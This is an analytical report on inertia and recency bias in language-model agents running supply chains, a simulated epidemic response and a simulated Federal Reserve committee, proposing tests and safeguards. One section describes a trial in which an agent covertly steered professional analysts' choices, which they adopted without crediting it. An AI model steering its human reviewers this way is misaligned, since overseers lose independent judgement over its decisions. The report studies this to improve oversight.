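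In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models run the firms in a supply chain. A typical retailer's orders were 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. Their autocorrelation is 0.006, so one order is almost no help in predicting the next. The agent let its stock run down and then ordered in bursts, although there was no extra charge for placing an order. This is a fault, but it doesn't look like inertia. Twelve orders are too few to rule out a mild case, however.

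The first claim therefore holds for some agents in some tasks. This justifies testing each agent on the task it will do, but it doesn't justify assuming that an untested agent has either fault.

### When slow adjustment costs more than it saves

Suppose hospitals in the simulated mayor's city lose many of their beds, so the right restriction jumps from 20% to 80%. With Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's parameters, an unchecked epidemic grows about 1.5-fold a week, or 5.5-fold in four weeks. The table compares a mayor who adjusts with an inertia of 0.791, the higher of the two World 1 estimates, with one who moves to 80% immediately. Daily cases are given as multiples of their level at the time of the jump. The calculation assumes almost everyone is still susceptible and leaves out random shocks and voluntary caution.

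| Weeks since the jump | Restriction with r = 0.791 | Daily cases with r = 0.791 | Daily cases after an immediate move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 42% | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 57% | 1.37 | 0.37 |

After four weeks, the inertial mayor has 3.7 times as many daily cases as the other mayor. With the lower inertia estimate of 0.493, the ratio would be 1.6, so the size of the loss depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the agent's true inertia.

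Slow adjustment can also be the better policy. Suppose instead that the right restriction stays the same, but the mayor has to estimate it from noisy data each week, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $s$. A mayor who follows every estimate misses by $s$ in a typical week. An inertial mayor averages over many estimates, and the typical miss is only

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1+r}}$$

With $s$ at 20 points and $r$ at 0.791, that is about 7 points.

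Real conditions combine noise with occasional jumps. If the cost of a miss grows with its square, inertia saves a little every quiet week and loses a lot after each jump. The two balance when jumps of size $J$ arrive once every $T$ weeks:

$$T = \frac{J^2}{s^2}\cdot\frac{r}{2(1-r)}$$

For jumps of 60 points and noise of 20, $T$ is 17 weeks. The slow mayor does better than one who follows every estimate if jumps are rarer than one every 17 weeks, and worse if they are more frequent.

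The random daily shocks in the mayor study make average weekly transmission vary by about 11%. If the mayor could read transmission exactly from each week's cases, this variation would cause an error of about 7 points in the estimated restriction needed to keep cases flat. $T$ would then be about 146 weeks, nearly three years. Squared misses also understate the damage from delay in an epidemic, because cases multiply while the mayor catches up. An inertia of 0.791 would therefore be hard to defend in that city, but it could suit a shop with erratic sales and stable customer tastes.

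Recency bias is more clearly a mistake in the experiments where researchers knew how much weight recent results should get. In the game with payoffs of 6 and 9, for instance, caution about noise could not justify following the last payoff.

### From the experiment to the job

Most of the evidence comes from small or older models, often tested without tools. A company would probably use a stronger and better-equipped agent, which might not have some of these faults.

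Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, compared weaker and stronger models in the beer game, a classic management exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order from the next firm up the chain. Goods take several periods to arrive, and small changes in customers' demand often turn into large swings in orders further up, which is known as the bullwhip effect. The researchers ran every condition 32 times for 20 periods. The table gives the median variance of orders when the same model ran all four firms, and results from people at two American universities.

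| Who placed the orders | Without shared information | With shared information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People | 20.5 and 30.9 | 17.6 and 19.8 |

The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, placed steadier orders than people or the weaker models from the same companies. But like people, all the models gave too little weight to goods already on the way. For example, a retailer that needs 40 more units and has 30 in transit should order 10. If it overlooks the units in transit, it will order 40 and end up with 30 more than it needs.

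In a regression by Jiang and colleagues, an extra unit in transit reduced the next order by less than an extra unit in the warehouse did in every condition (p < 0.001), although the two should reduce it equally. The test treated 128 firms as independent, but each firm's orders depended on its neighbours' and there were only 32 separate chains, so the p-value is probably too small.

This mistake is closer to forgetting one's own recent orders than to repeating them, and it is neither policy inertia nor recency bias. But the study shows that a decision fault can persist in a stronger model while doing less damage, which is a reason to retest new models rather than assume the fault has gone. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are no longer current.

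There is very little evidence from agents at work. No one seems to have published a lag coefficient or a replay test for an agent that runs a real business. Luna's lapse over its own policy in the San Francisco shop is not evidence of how its weekly settings depend on one another. For now, the claim that these tendencies carry over to deployment is an extrapolation. Better tools in a real job might weaken them, or months of history for the model to copy might strengthen them.

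A successful trial doesn't settle the question either, because one good quarter is a single run, and another run could go differently. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) points out that agents' decisions can vary even when demand and the state of the business are the same. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), Long and colleagues found that orders varied widely when they reran the same beer game.

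### What a good score can hide

An agent can do well on the measure its owner checks every week, such as the share of customer demand met, and still do badly overall. In *MANGO Arena*, every model met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but the supply chain as a whole scored below simple scripted policies in five of the six combinations of model and condition. The variance of the retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a standard restocking rule.

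The same problem appeared when Jiang and colleagues gave one firm further up the chain a stronger model and the firms didn't share information. That firm's own costs fell, but the chain's total cost rose. In the reversal game, too, one model won almost as often as people but rarely switched after a loss.

Setting interest rates is a more demanding case. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the Federal Reserve committee that sets them, with language-model agents playing its members. The simulation correctly classified 90.8% of decisions as a rise, a cut or no change across 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026.

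Central banks usually leave rates alone, so a forecaster that always predicts "no change" would also score well. Kazinnik and Sinclair report that such a forecaster gets 66.1% of the decisions right and comes within a quarter of a percentage point of the actual rate 88.1% of the time. The simulated committee comes that close 94.5% of the time, a modest improvement. The difference is larger in the 74 meetings where the rate moved. The simulation got the direction right in 91.9% of them, while the "no change" forecaster necessarily got none right.

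This is good evidence that the simulated committee is not merely repeating the last rate, but weaker evidence that it moves the rate far enough. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by 0.75 percentage points in each of June, July, September and November 2022. Kazinnik and Sinclair write that the simulation delivered half-point steps at the 2022 meetings, but the predicted rates they list imply rises of only 0.355, 0.375, 0.225 and 0.255 points. All four predictions still count as correct, because any increase of at least 0.125 points is scored as a rise.

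Kazinnik and Sinclair also reset the simulation to the true rate before every meeting so that they could judge each decision by itself. This kept errors from accumulating, but an agent in charge of a real rate would start each meeting from its own last decision. The four simulated rises add up to 1.21 points, while the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 3 points. Without the resets, an agent could have fallen almost 1.8 points behind, unless it moved faster as it saw the gap widen. The published test can't show whether it would have moved faster.

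Predictions made before the event are a harder test, and there are only two results so far. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded their simulation's predictions of a rate cut at that month's meeting and a rise in June. The rate stayed the same both times, so the simulation was wrong at both meetings, where the "no change" forecaster would have been right. They have since corrected the software, and the new version gets both meetings right in hindsight.

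A more basic limit of this kind of score is that it measures agreement with the Federal Reserve, which probably has some inertia of its own. An agent that copied the Fed's habits perfectly would score 100% whether or not those habits were wise.

### Whether a reviewer would notice

Many companies plan to have a person approve an agent's decisions. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) tested how independent that person's judgement is likely to be. The study asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of an AI agent, and then recommend expanding or ending it.

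*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes analysts who made four choices during their work in which both options were defensible. For example, they could measure a farm's output per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each choice, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest argument for it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 percentage points) that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had pushed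 its final recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

The trial supports only limited conclusions, because the researchers had told the agent to argue for one side and tested only one task. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent may also have improved the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

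These findings are compatible, because an agent can help a person avoid coding errors and still determine the choices that have no obvious right answer. Keeping a restriction at 40% for one more week is such a choice. It looks reasonable by itself, the agent can give a sensible argument for it, and the reviewer would have to compare it with earlier weeks to see a problem. The trial didn't test repeated approvals, so it can't show how often reviewers would miss inertia, but it gives little reason to expect they would catch it without help.

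People also find it hard to notice a loss when they can't see the alternative. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded people's real belongings without human involvement once the market opened. In two of the market's four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with the weaker model got clearly worse prices, but rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger model. A shop owner whose agent orders too slowly is in a similar position, because the accounts don't show what a better agent would have earned.

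### Safeguards and the causes they address

An agent may keep an old setting because it misunderstands its environment, copies its earlier answers or treats the current setting as the default. A safeguard that removes one of these causes may not affect the others.

| Safeguard | Cause it addresses | Evidence so far | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal knowledge in the prompt | Misunderstanding how decisions affect later conditions | About a third fewer cases in the mayor's city, but no separate test of inertia | It may push the agent towards strictness without improving its judgement |
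| Cleared history | Copying earlier answers | Higher average scores for three small models | The agent loses facts that it needs |
| Statistical tool | Giving data the wrong weight | Tested in chemistry, where removing the history had more effect | The agent may filter the tool's advice |
| Fixed review dates | Treating the current setting as the default | No test found | The review may ignore useful information in the current setting |
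| Limits on change | Overreacting to new data | Budget caps tested in the beer game | The limit creates inertia of its own |
| Alarms for shifts in the data | Recognising a lasting change too late | Proposed for supply chains but not tested there | False alarms |

Averaging several answers mainly addresses random variation. In World 1 of the mayor study, averaging did harm when used alone but helped when combined with the causal paragraph, so safeguards need testing in the combination a company plans to use.

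Limits on change are the clearest example of how a remedy for one fault can worsen the other. Long and colleagues capped the budgets of their ordering agents to prevent panic buying, which is sensible when the danger is a sudden huge order. But if the mayor could change the restriction by at most 10 points a week, even a perfectly responsive mayor would set 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% in the first four weeks after the jump from 20% to 80%. That is about as slow as the mayor with an inertia of 0.791, who would set 33%, 42%, 50% and 57% without the limit.

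With a fixed review date, the software could instead prompt the model every fourth week to decide from the facts alone, without stating the current restriction. In the same example, the mayor would reach 80% by the fourth week at the latest if the model judged the facts correctly. As in a replay test, the prompt would have to include an estimate of how fast the disease would spread without restrictions and leave out old notes that mention the current setting.

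An alarm could shorten the delay further. For the mayor whose weekly estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the software could raise an alarm whenever a new estimate is more than 40 points from the current restriction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the alarm would catch the 60-point jump in its first week about 83% of the time, but there would also be about three false alarms a year. An alarm could bring forward the next review or suspend the limit on change. The agent could then respond slowly to noise and quickly to a real shift, which no fixed value of $r$ allows. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* mentions a proposal by Dhar for an agent that watches for early signs of disruption, but Dhar did not test it.

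The aim is for human reviewers to form a view before the agent influences it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the researchers behind the analysts' trial suggest that an agent could present the best argument for each option or first ask for the person's own assessment. The trial tested neither remedy. For recurring decisions, a reviewer could write down a setting before seeing the agent's, and the software could show how both had changed over the past few months.

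### What to require before an agent decides alone

A company could object that people have the same faults, so requiring an unbiased agent would only keep a worse decision-maker in charge. This is a fair point about the standard. In the beer game, for instance, the reasoning models' orders were steadier than people's. An agent should only have to do better than whoever would otherwise make the decision.

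Agents justify extra care because their mistakes may vary less than people's. Different managers tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out across a large organisation, but a thousand shops that use the same model with the same prompt could all be slow to respond to the same change. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent in the analysts' trial no side to argue, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

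The tests should use the complete agent, with the same model, prompt, memory and safeguards it will have in use, and its earlier decisions should affect the situations it faces later. Some runs should include a sudden lasting change and others only noise, so that an agent can't pass them all by always reacting or never reacting. The tests should also compare the agent's results with those of simple rules, including one that never changes the setting and one that always follows the newest figure. Replay tests can then show whether a poor result comes from the previous setting, the newest data or something else.

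The pass mark should come from the cost of delay in the task. In the mayor's city, cases stop growing once the restriction passes 62.5%. If the city can tolerate only two weeks of delay after the jump from 20% to 80%, the agent needs

$$80 - 60r^2 \geq 62.5$$

so its inertia must be no higher than 0.54. The mayor's lower estimate of 0.493 would pass and the higher one of 0.791 would fail. If the city could wait six weeks, the limit would rise to 0.81 and both would pass.
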